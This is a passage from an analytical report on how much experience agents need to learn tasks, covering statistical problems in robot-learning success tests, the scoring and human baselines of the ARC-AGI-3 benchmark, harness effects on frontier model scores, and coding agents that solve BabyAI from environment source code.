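As in BabyAI, repeated checks make a lucky pass more likely. Liu and colleagues report the minimum training time at which AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts. A robot with a true success rate of 95% would pass such a test about 8% of the time, but if the experimenters tested it at ten points during training, it would have about a 55% chance of passing at least once. Retesting the saved network is quick in a simulator but slow on a robot. If each attempt and reset took ten seconds, 50 attempts would take just over eight minutes, as long as the training for either plug.

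The main result in *ReF-HIL* has the same problem, but with a lower target success rate and fewer attempts in the window. Starting from 20 demonstrations, the method took 18 to 63 minutes, not counting pretraining, to first reach 90% success over 20 successive attempts. A robot with a true success rate of 80% has about a 21% chance of succeeding in at least 18 of 20 attempts, so some of the reported times are probably too short. RL-100 also tracked its progress through practice attempts, because Lei and colleagues thought frequent separate tests would take too many resources, but its final tests were longer.

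Researchers also need to know whether training would work again if repeated. *ReF-HIL* ran its final tests in three batches of 20 attempts per task, and states that the reported spread is between batches, not between independent training runs. Gear assembly succeeded 95% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single network with a constant 95% success rate would show a standard deviation of about 4.9 points between batches of 20 by chance, so luck in testing could explain the whole spread. Two other tasks had a 100% success rate with a standard deviation of zero, but 60 successes in 60 attempts show only that the true rate is probably above 95%.

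Lin and colleagues also tested each task after training with three sets of 20 attempts. UniIntervene++ succeeded in 269 of 300 attempts and the best alternatives in 251. If the methods were equally good, luck in testing would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. But that calculation treats the trained networks as fixed, and training them again could widen or narrow the gap.

Repeating the training is the direct way to find out how often it works, but each repetition takes as much robot time as the first. Liu and colleagues did this for one task, inserting the power plug, and all five runs ended at or near 100% success. By the same calculation as before, five good runs out of five support only the conclusion that training works more than 55% of the time.

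## ARC-AGI-3: actions needed in unfamiliar games, compared with people

The RL-100 robot practised folding towels about 1,550 times before it stopped failing. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well an agent does with no practice. It counts the actions the agent needs to finish a game it has never seen, and compares that number with the number people needed on their first attempt.

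The idea goes back to François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation with Mike Knoop. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he proposed judging a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills, not by how skilled it is at particular tasks. By this standard, a program that plays Go superbly after millions of practice games may not be very intelligent. Chollet's definition of intelligence includes the amount of experience a system needs, which BabyAI's designers had treated as a practical concern.

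The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks consisted of puzzles with a few worked examples each, so every solver got the same data. In a game, players choose what to try and can use as much experience as they need. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) introduced the number of actions as a measure of how efficiently a player turns information from the game into a working strategy.

### Games without instructions

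The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by trying things. In one game, the player has to carry a symbol across a map and transform it along the way until it matches another object.

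The designers wanted the games to require as little prior knowledge as possible. Players need to understand objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar.

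Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The preview games had been too easy to beat by brute force, so the designers aimed to reject levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. StochasticGoose, a small network that won the preview competition, used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. It completed 18 levels and took 255,964 actions.

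A player only has to complete each level once, so the target is a single success instead of a 99% success rate, and there are no separate test episodes. The action count includes exploration (finding out how the game works) and execution (carrying out a plan). To see how much of the count is exploration, the foundation compares the best first attempt with the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game.

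### From actions to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. An action is any key press or click that the player submits to the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count.

For each level, the foundation sets the human baseline at the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. If the number of people is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. An agent that uses *a* actions on a level with a baseline of *h* scores (*h*/*a*)². With a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

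ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits the score for a level to 115%. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent can't make up for a level it didn't complete by using fewer actions on the others. The final score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

Here is an invented game with five levels, of which the agent completes four:

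| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 6.25% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 115% (400% before the limit) | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 5 |

The weighted sum is 0.0625 + 0.5 + 3 + 4.6 = 8.16, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 54%. The agent could have scored at most 10/15, or 67%, without completing the last level.

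The designers square the ratio to penalise brute force. Without squaring, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which they thought would not separate near-human play clearly enough from much worse play. But the score is harder to interpret than a ratio of two counts, whose plain meaning led Hansen and colleagues to prefer counting evaluations. An agent could score 40% by completing every level with 58% more actions than the baseline, or by playing the first three of five levels as efficiently as people and then getting stuck.

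To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. In an official run, the lowest score for completing a level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%, and the example of 100 actions against 10 can't occur. The designers call the limit's effect negligible because such slow levels score almost nothing anyway. But a stopped agent also can't play later levels. If it needed six times the baseline for the first of five levels and then played the other four at human efficiency, it would score 94% without the limit and zero with it.

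### The people behind the baseline

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public for 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and typically spent 7 to 8 minutes on it. A game qualified for the benchmark if at least two of those people completed every level.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's action count, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why both rules changed in April 2026. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so matching the second-best player took luck as well as skill. The 100% limit also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100% overall. ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the limit to 115%.

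The foundation said the change moved overall scores by half a percentage point for both people and AI, but it can affect the score on a single level much more. Suppose the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 15. The score of an agent that took 20 would rise from 25% to 56%. Scores stayed the same on levels that only two or three people completed, because the second-best player is also the median.

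The change makes the earliest results hard to compare with later ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists the launch scores as 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The April version of the paper lists 0.50% for Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.20% for GPT-5.4. An easier baseline and a higher limit can't lower a score, so the runs or the rounding must have changed too. These differences matter little now that models score far above 1%, but they show that the first ranking was uncertain.

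A median over people who completed a level leaves out everyone who failed. In the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished. Only two of the 14 people who tried the game bp35 completed its last level, so the baseline for that level is the slower player's action count. If the foundation had included the other 12, the median player would have had no action count for completing the level.

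The baseline therefore describes a typical successful player, who is better than the average tester. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. AI agents have a limit on actions but not on time. Testers were asked to wrap up after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30, so some of those who failed may have run out of time.

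The foundation's announcement contrasted humans, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with AI systems that scored below 1%. The Decoder pointed out at launch that the two figures are on different scales. The 100% means that at least two people finished each game, whereas the AI figure is a squared measure of efficiency. On the AI scale, humans would have scored about 48%. That gap is still very large, so the objection applies more to how the result was described than to the result itself.

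### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

Frontier models barely improved at first, then improved very quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives 1.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% and completed five games that no model had completed before.

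The later results come in two versions because the foundation now uses two harnesses. A harness is the software around a language model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The other, called the provider adapter, uses the memory features that a company has built for its own models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
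|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A dash means there is no comparable figure. The last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, who reports the results the foundation released on 4 December.

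The GPT-6 Astra results, from September 2026, were the first to match people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 98.6% in a run with the adapter. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a frontier model works out how a game functions, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could complete the games.

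When scores are this close to 100%, they no longer show which agent learns from less experience. An agent reaches the 115% limit on a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using half as many as the baseline doesn't raise its score further. The difference between 99.9% and 100% therefore doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra needs fewer actions than GPT-6 Astra. The raw number of actions per level would show this, and would remain useful however good the models become. The foundation is instead moving to ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

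### What a model remembers between actions

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, because it could finish long commercial video games. They found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most about 42 frames. Some levels take people around 50 actions, so the start of a level could be dropped from the history before the model finished it.

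OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning from earlier turns and the other, called compaction, to summarise old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the figures aren't comparable because Opus 5 earned its score on the harder private games. Using the same harness for both, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

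The designers had good reasons to use a plain harness. They had hired researchers to build harnesses with a few public games in mind, then tested these on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. A score achieved with a specially written harness partly measures the cleverness of the people who wrote it. The foundation also published a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves recorded from people. Chollet argued that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need specially written help, since ordinary people can play at a test centre without any.

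OpenAI's objection was different because it concerned settings that any customer can switch on and that nobody had designed for these games. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted this and allowed general settings, but still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He acknowledged that companies would then be tested under different conditions, but considered this acceptable if they reported the settings and the cost.

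The foundation later ran GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games, which it reserves for testing commercial models, with both harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness ($ thousands) | Cost, provider adapter ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
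| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

Preserving the model's memory affected its score much more than the reasoning setting did. With the adapter, the model scored 34 points higher at the lowest setting than it did without the adapter at the highest. Scores with the adapter vary so little that the 99.9%, the best of six runs, may be partly luck. The other five average 98%. A repeat would probably score slightly lower, as it would for BabyAI, which takes the best score from each run.

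Many readers first saw the 99.9% score in a misleading comparison. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so the change of harness explains only part of the apparent jump.

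The adapter is closer to the conditions of the human tests, because people don't lose their train of thought after every key press. It also shows what customers would get from the model. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, and it tests whether a model can choose what to write down. However, scores from the standard harness are not strictly comparable over time, because the foundation changed the standard prompt around the release of Opus 4.8 to invite models to carry notes forward.

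### Reasoning, money and earlier experience

Only actions are counted, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning to save one key press. The human testers had little reason to be so careful. They received $5 per completed game, however many actions they took, and trying something was often quicker than working it out. People asked to use as few actions as possible might have set a harder baseline. GPT-6 Astra's advantage of 51.7% may therefore reflect a difference in goals as well as in learning.

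GPT-6 Astra also cost more per game than the human testers. Its best run with the adapter cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, and its best run with the standard harness cost about $475 per game. The foundation paid its testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. If 42% of attempts succeed, as in the public games, a game completed by a person costs about $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus, so GPT-6 Astra cost roughly ten times as much. The private games are harder for people, which would narrow the gap.

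ARC Prize also makes a comparison that is much less favourable to AI, based on the energy a person's brain uses. At 20 watts and ordinary electricity prices, the brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of energy in a 90-minute session. That figure leaves out everything else a person needs, whereas a model's price covers hardware, staff and profit, so comparing prices seems fairer.

The largest omission from the action count is what the player learned before the game started. Ebbinghaus learned verse faster than nonsense syllables partly because he already knew the language. Adults come to ARC-AGI-3 with decades of experience of objects and space, and often of video games, while a language model has its pretraining. StochasticGoose had no such background, which is a large part of why it needed a quarter of a million actions in the preview games, where people often needed a few hundred.

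Limiting the games to basic knowledge reduces the advantage of knowing many facts, but it doesn't stop developers from training models on similar games. The designers believe something like this happened with the earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. When they tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, its reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt never mentioned it. They also describe how a developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The model might then have to learn hardly anything to solve a new puzzle. The designers made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones so that such training would be less useful.

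The harness results are some evidence that GPT-6 Astra was learning during the games. A model that already knew how the games worked would have lost little when the harness discarded its reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra lost more than 35 points at every setting. Its notes also show that it built up a description of each game as it played, using a shorthand it invented for objects, positions and planned moves, such as "extend8 to3". This evidence doesn't rule out earlier practice on similar games, which could have taught the model how to investigate a new one.

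*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which the two kinds of experience are easier to separate. It uses a freely available language model and ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. In each game, it tests possible rules with short batches of actions, then saves the confirmed rules, the rejected ones and reusable scripts to files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won the competition with 72.56% on the final private test.

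Frieder's network isn't trained on the test games, so everything the agent learns about a game is in its files and its context (the text it can currently see). The action count therefore starts after the model has learned to read, write programs and test hypotheses, whereas BabyAI's count includes learning what a ball or a key is. For one of the selected submissions, Frieder used weights trained by reinforcement learning on recorded attempts, and the action count doesn't include those attempts either.

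## Coding agents that solve BabyAI with no demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues measured how much experience an agent still needed when it was given the environment's source code, and found that it needed none on six BabyAI tasks. The source code gave the agent the rules, which a player in ARC-AGI-3 has to discover by trying things.

### Programs written from the rules

The agent was Codex, running GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. It read the code that determines what each action does and when an attempt succeeds, then wrote a program to do the task. The program chooses actions without calling the language model. It gets only the observations a conventional agent would get, which in BabyAI are the instruction and the 7 × 7 view, but it can remember earlier parts of the episode.

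On most benchmarks, the agent could run its drafts and study the results. Zhang and colleagues counted every step of these trials, but not separate tests whose results the agent never saw. They allowed up to 1,600 episodes per task. For conventional reinforcement learning, they counted training steps but not regular tests or practice inside a learned model.

The BabyAI experiment was stricter, because the agent could not run anything in the environment. Its only data was 0, 64, 256 or 2,000 recorded demonstrations per task. The researchers repeated each setting three times and tested the programs on 100 held-out seeds, which determine the missions.

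| Task | Decision Transformer, 2,000 demonstrations | Programs, no demonstrations | Programs, 256 demonstrations | Programs, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoToLocal | 80.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoToSeq | 70.3% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| PutNextLocal | 12.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| UnlockLocalDist | 84.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BossLevel | 45.3% | 100% | 98% | 95.7% |
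| Average | 65.3% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.3% |

Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from recent history, had the best average among six learned baselines. With 64 demonstrations, the programs again succeeded every time. On BossLevel, the 2019 agent still failed 23% of missions after a million demonstrations.

The baselines' scores are little help in estimating how many demonstrations they would need. Two thousand demonstrations is less than 1% of what the 2019 agent needed for PutNextLocal, so a low score on that level was almost certain.

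A perfect score on 100 missions supports a success rate above 97%, but BabyAI's designers required 99%. Repeating the experiment three times doesn't provide 300 independent missions, because every program faced the same 100. Pooling the six tasks gives 600 successes, which support an average success rate above 99.5%, but the rate on one task could still be lower. A few hundred more missions per task would show whether the success rate on each task meets the 99% requirement.

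### Why more demonstrations did not help

The programs already had perfect scores without demonstrations, so extra data could not improve the scores. The drop at 256 demonstrations comes entirely from GoToSeq and BossLevel. The agents wrote new programs for each setting, and a mistake in one program can lower the average of three. For example, two perfect programs and one that succeeds 85% of the time would produce the 95% average on GoToSeq. Three programs are too few to show that the demonstrations did any harm.

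The demonstrations could have done some harm, though. The sets of 64 and 256 demonstrations showed the whole grid, which the finished program can't see, so a rule copied from them might depend on hidden information. An agent that can't run its program may also judge it by how closely it matches the recorded actions, and a close match doesn't guarantee success. Zhang and colleagues describe this problem in a program for a simulated walking robot. The agent chose a version that was better at predicting the recorded actions in promising situations. In the final test, the robot ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes.

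More data also did little for the programs on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. The program scored 41.0 with 10 recorded runs and 42.7 with 1,000, while CQL, a conventional method for learning from recorded data, went from 40.9 to 49.1. On this task, too, the ranking depends on how much data the methods are given.

### What the 1,789 steps were for

When the agent could test its drafts, Zhang and colleagues set a target for each task and counted steps. These are the results for four MiniGrid tasks, which take place in the same kind of grid as BabyAI:

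| Task | DQN | DreamerV3 | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | not reached | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| FourRooms | not reached | 3,100,000 | 3,651 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 533,333 | 3,500,000 (1 of 3 runs) | 1,643 |
| Memory | not reached | not reached | 1,221 |

On DoorKey, where the player needs a key to get through a locked door, the program used about 220 times fewer steps than DreamerV3. But the target on all four tasks was a success rate of 80%, which allows 20 times as many failures as BabyAI's 99%. A stricter target would probably have widened the gap, because the programs eventually scored 100% on all four tasks in every run, whereas DreamerV3 would have needed more training to get from 80% to 99%, if it got there at all.

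The programs used most of their steps to confirm that they worked. The count runs to the end of the first 100-episode test that meets the target, so the 1,789 steps on DoorKey cover at least 100 episodes averaging fewer than 18 steps. On Spread, a coordination task for three agents with a limit of 25 steps per episode, the count was 2,500. That equals 100 full-length episodes, which leaves no steps for earlier trials. These counts therefore measure the length of the required test more than they measure learning. Confirming a 99% success rate on DoorKey with 299 successes in a row would take about 5,350 steps, even if the program never changed.

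The rules for DreamerV3 were more lenient. Its tests used 20 episodes after every 100,000 training steps, and none of these test episodes counted toward its total. An agent with a true success rate of 70% would pass such a test about 24% of the time, so some of the baselines' counts may be too low.

Each coding session covered four related tasks, which gave the programs an advantage of their own. What the agent learned about doors or walls on one task could help it on the next, whereas DreamerV3 started each task from scratch. Neither difference comes close to explaining a factor of 220.

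The advantage was much smaller where balance mattered. The agent used 529,773 steps to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, only 16% fewer than the 633,333 used by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. A programmer who knows the equations of motion still has to work out how to keep the robot upright.

### Counting the runs that failed

The published mean of 3.5 million steps for DreamerV3 on Dynamic Obstacles comes from the only one of three runs that reached the target. It leaves out the 20 million steps used by the other two, which each ran to the limit of 10 million without reaching it. Dividing the steps used in all runs by the number of successes gives an average runtime of (3.5 + 10 + 10) ÷ 1 = 23.5 million steps. By this measure, DreamerV3 needed about 44 times as many steps as DQN, compared with 6.6 times using the published means. The estimate is weak because it rests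 on a single success, and the other two runs might have succeeded with a longer limit.

The same correction reduces the programs' advantage on 8m_vs_9m, a StarCraft II combat task in which eight soldiers face nine. Two of the three runs reached the target, after an average of 27,413 steps. The third could have used up to 1,600 episodes of 120 steps, or 192,000 steps, which would raise the average runtime to about 123,000 steps per success. The best conventional method succeeded in all three runs, with an average of 320,452 steps. The programs' advantage therefore shrinks from a factor of 12 to possibly as little as 2.6.

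### What a count of zero means

Hand-written programs need no demonstrations. BabyAI's own bot, for example, solves every level without learning from any episodes. The 2019 counts included the demonstrations an agent needed to learn what words mean and what keys do, but Codex could read what keys do in the source code, and GPT-6 Astra had already learned what the words mean.

This time, nobody had to write the program by hand. With 2,000 demonstrations, the model usage cost an average of $3.09 per BabyAI task. Needing zero demonstrations more than achieves the thousandfold reduction that the 2019 researchers called for, but only where someone has already written the environment as code, which isn't the case for a user's kitchen.

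The count of zero demonstrations may also leave out practice in a simulator the agent built itself. In Maze2D, a navigation task, the instructions barred the agent from running the real environment but let it build an approximate model and test programs there. It used such a model to compare nine controllers from 2,970 recorded starting positions. If the BabyAI runs followed the same rules, the agent could have written its own version of the grid world and tested its programs on any number of missions. Leaving out that practice would be consistent with how the study treats DreamerV3, since it also doesn't count DreamerV3's practice inside its learned model, but zero demonstrations would then not rule out trial and error.

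The source code may even have contained a solution, because the bot's code is public along with the rest of the platform. The paper's appendix doesn't specify whether Codex could read it. If it could, Codex might have adapted the bot's stack of subgoals instead of inventing a strategy, though it would still have had to interpret the written instructions, which the bot doesn't do. The programs also kept track of past observations. The one for GoToRedBall, for example, used them to build a map.

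Hiding the bot's file would not fully solve the problem. BabyAI has been public since 2018, and its code, the papers about it and the bot's recorded demonstrations could all be in GPT-6 Astra's pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Changing a rule, for example so that a red key opens only blue doors, could test whether the agent follows the code it is given or the version it may remember.

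### Agents denied the source code

Zhang and colleagues also tested agents without the source code, which had only a description of the task and its inputs and outputs, along with the usual trials. Across 16 tasks, agents with the source code scored higher on eight, lower on three, and the same on five. Those five included all four MiniGrid tasks, where both kinds of agent scored 100%. So general knowledge and some trial and error were enough for grid worlds like BabyAI's. The comparison covers final scores rather than the steps needed to reach a target score, so it doesn't show how much experience the source code saved.

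The source code did make the programs more efficient in FourRooms, where each internal wall has exactly one opening. Programs written with access to the code used this rule to infer walls they had not seen, and needed 28.4 actions per episode. The three programs written without access did not use the rule and needed 34.4. If GPT-6 Astra had remembered the environment's code in detail, it would probably have used the rule even without access. This is only weak evidence against memorisation in BabyAI, because FourRooms is a different task.

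Access to the source code mattered far more when the agent couldn't run trials. In Kitchen, a simulated robot arm must complete four tasks, such as moving a kettle, and the agent learns only from recordings. On the dataset with few complete examples, programs written with the source code finished all four tasks in 92% of episodes, compared with 3% for those written without it. The recorded rewards show that the robot has completed a task but not which object it involved, and the source code supplies the missing task definition.

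There is no such comparison for BabyAI. Its content resembles MiniGrid's, which suggests that the agent could manage without the source code. But as in Kitchen, the agent had no trials. An experiment with no source code, demonstrations or trials would show how much of the perfect score came from pretraining and the task description alone.

Even with the source code, an agent sometimes needs trials. In another experiment, the agent revised its programs for new conditions without running them. When the view in MiniGrid shrank to 5 × 5 cells, the old programs almost always failed, but one revision restored success rates of at least 98.7%. Revision worked less reliably for a combat program written for eight soldiers against nine. After one revision, it won 94% of battles with ten soldiers against eleven, 14% with five against six, and none with 27 against 30. An agent can work out most of a BabyAI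 solution from the rules, such as finding the object, fetching the key and opening the door, but it can't tell from the rules of a battle which tactics will win.

### Language-model agents that learn by interaction

The programs in this study receive the same kind of coded view as the 2019 agent and move one step at a time. Several other recent agents use a version of BabyAI that is easier for a language model. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using text descriptions of the grid, and its success rate rose from 66.7% to 96.7%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 94.4% without this training. The published percentages fit a test of 90 missions, so the trained model completed 87 and o3 completed 85. A gap of two missions could easily be chance, so o3 did about as well with its broader abilities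 as the smaller model did with practice.

The amount of practice an agent needs in this version is hard to compare with the 2019 counts, because the interface does part of the task. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes this interface, which comes from the AgentGym software that Xi and colleagues also built on. It gives the agent a description in words, such as that a red ball is three steps ahead. It also offers actions such as "go to red ball 1" and finds the route for the agent. In GoToRedBall, for which the 2019 agent needed at least 50,000 demonstrations, an agent that can see the ball only has to choose the action that repeats the instruction.

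PriorZero uses a language model to suggest promising actions to a second network, which plans ahead in a learned model of the environment. Xiong and colleagues trained it on 18 levels at once for about 100,000 steps. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps, so training took at least 5,000 episodes, or roughly 280 per level. That total is far smaller than the 2019 agent's 1.4 million or more episodes for PickupLoc alone, but the two are hard to compare because one PriorZero step can be a walk across several rooms.

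The result is also on a different scale, average return instead of success rate. PriorZero reached an average return of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the same system without the language model. The return for a completed mission is 1 − 0.9t/T, where t is the number of steps used and T the number allowed, and a failure scores zero. If 20 steps are allowed, an agent that always succeeds in 4 steps averages 0.82, and one that succeeds 90% of the time in 2 steps averages almost the same. We therefore can't tell from the average how close PriorZero came to 99% success. It can't have been very close across all 18 levels, because the return on GoToImpUnlock stayed near zero. On SynthLoc, where instructions describe objects by their location, PriorZero reached 0.96 and the version without the language model reached zero, which is enough to account for the difference between the two averages.

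*Agentic Episodic Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses text, but its agent learns by storing experiences instead of retraining the language model. The agent records the action that led to the best result in each situation. The language model describes the current situation and judges whether the next choice is important enough to consult this memory. On five BabyAI tasks, the agent learned with two to six times less data than the comparison methods. The paper reports that only this agent solved UnlockLocal and calls its success rate of above 90% "near-perfect", but an agent that fails one mission in ten has not solved the level by the 2019 standard.
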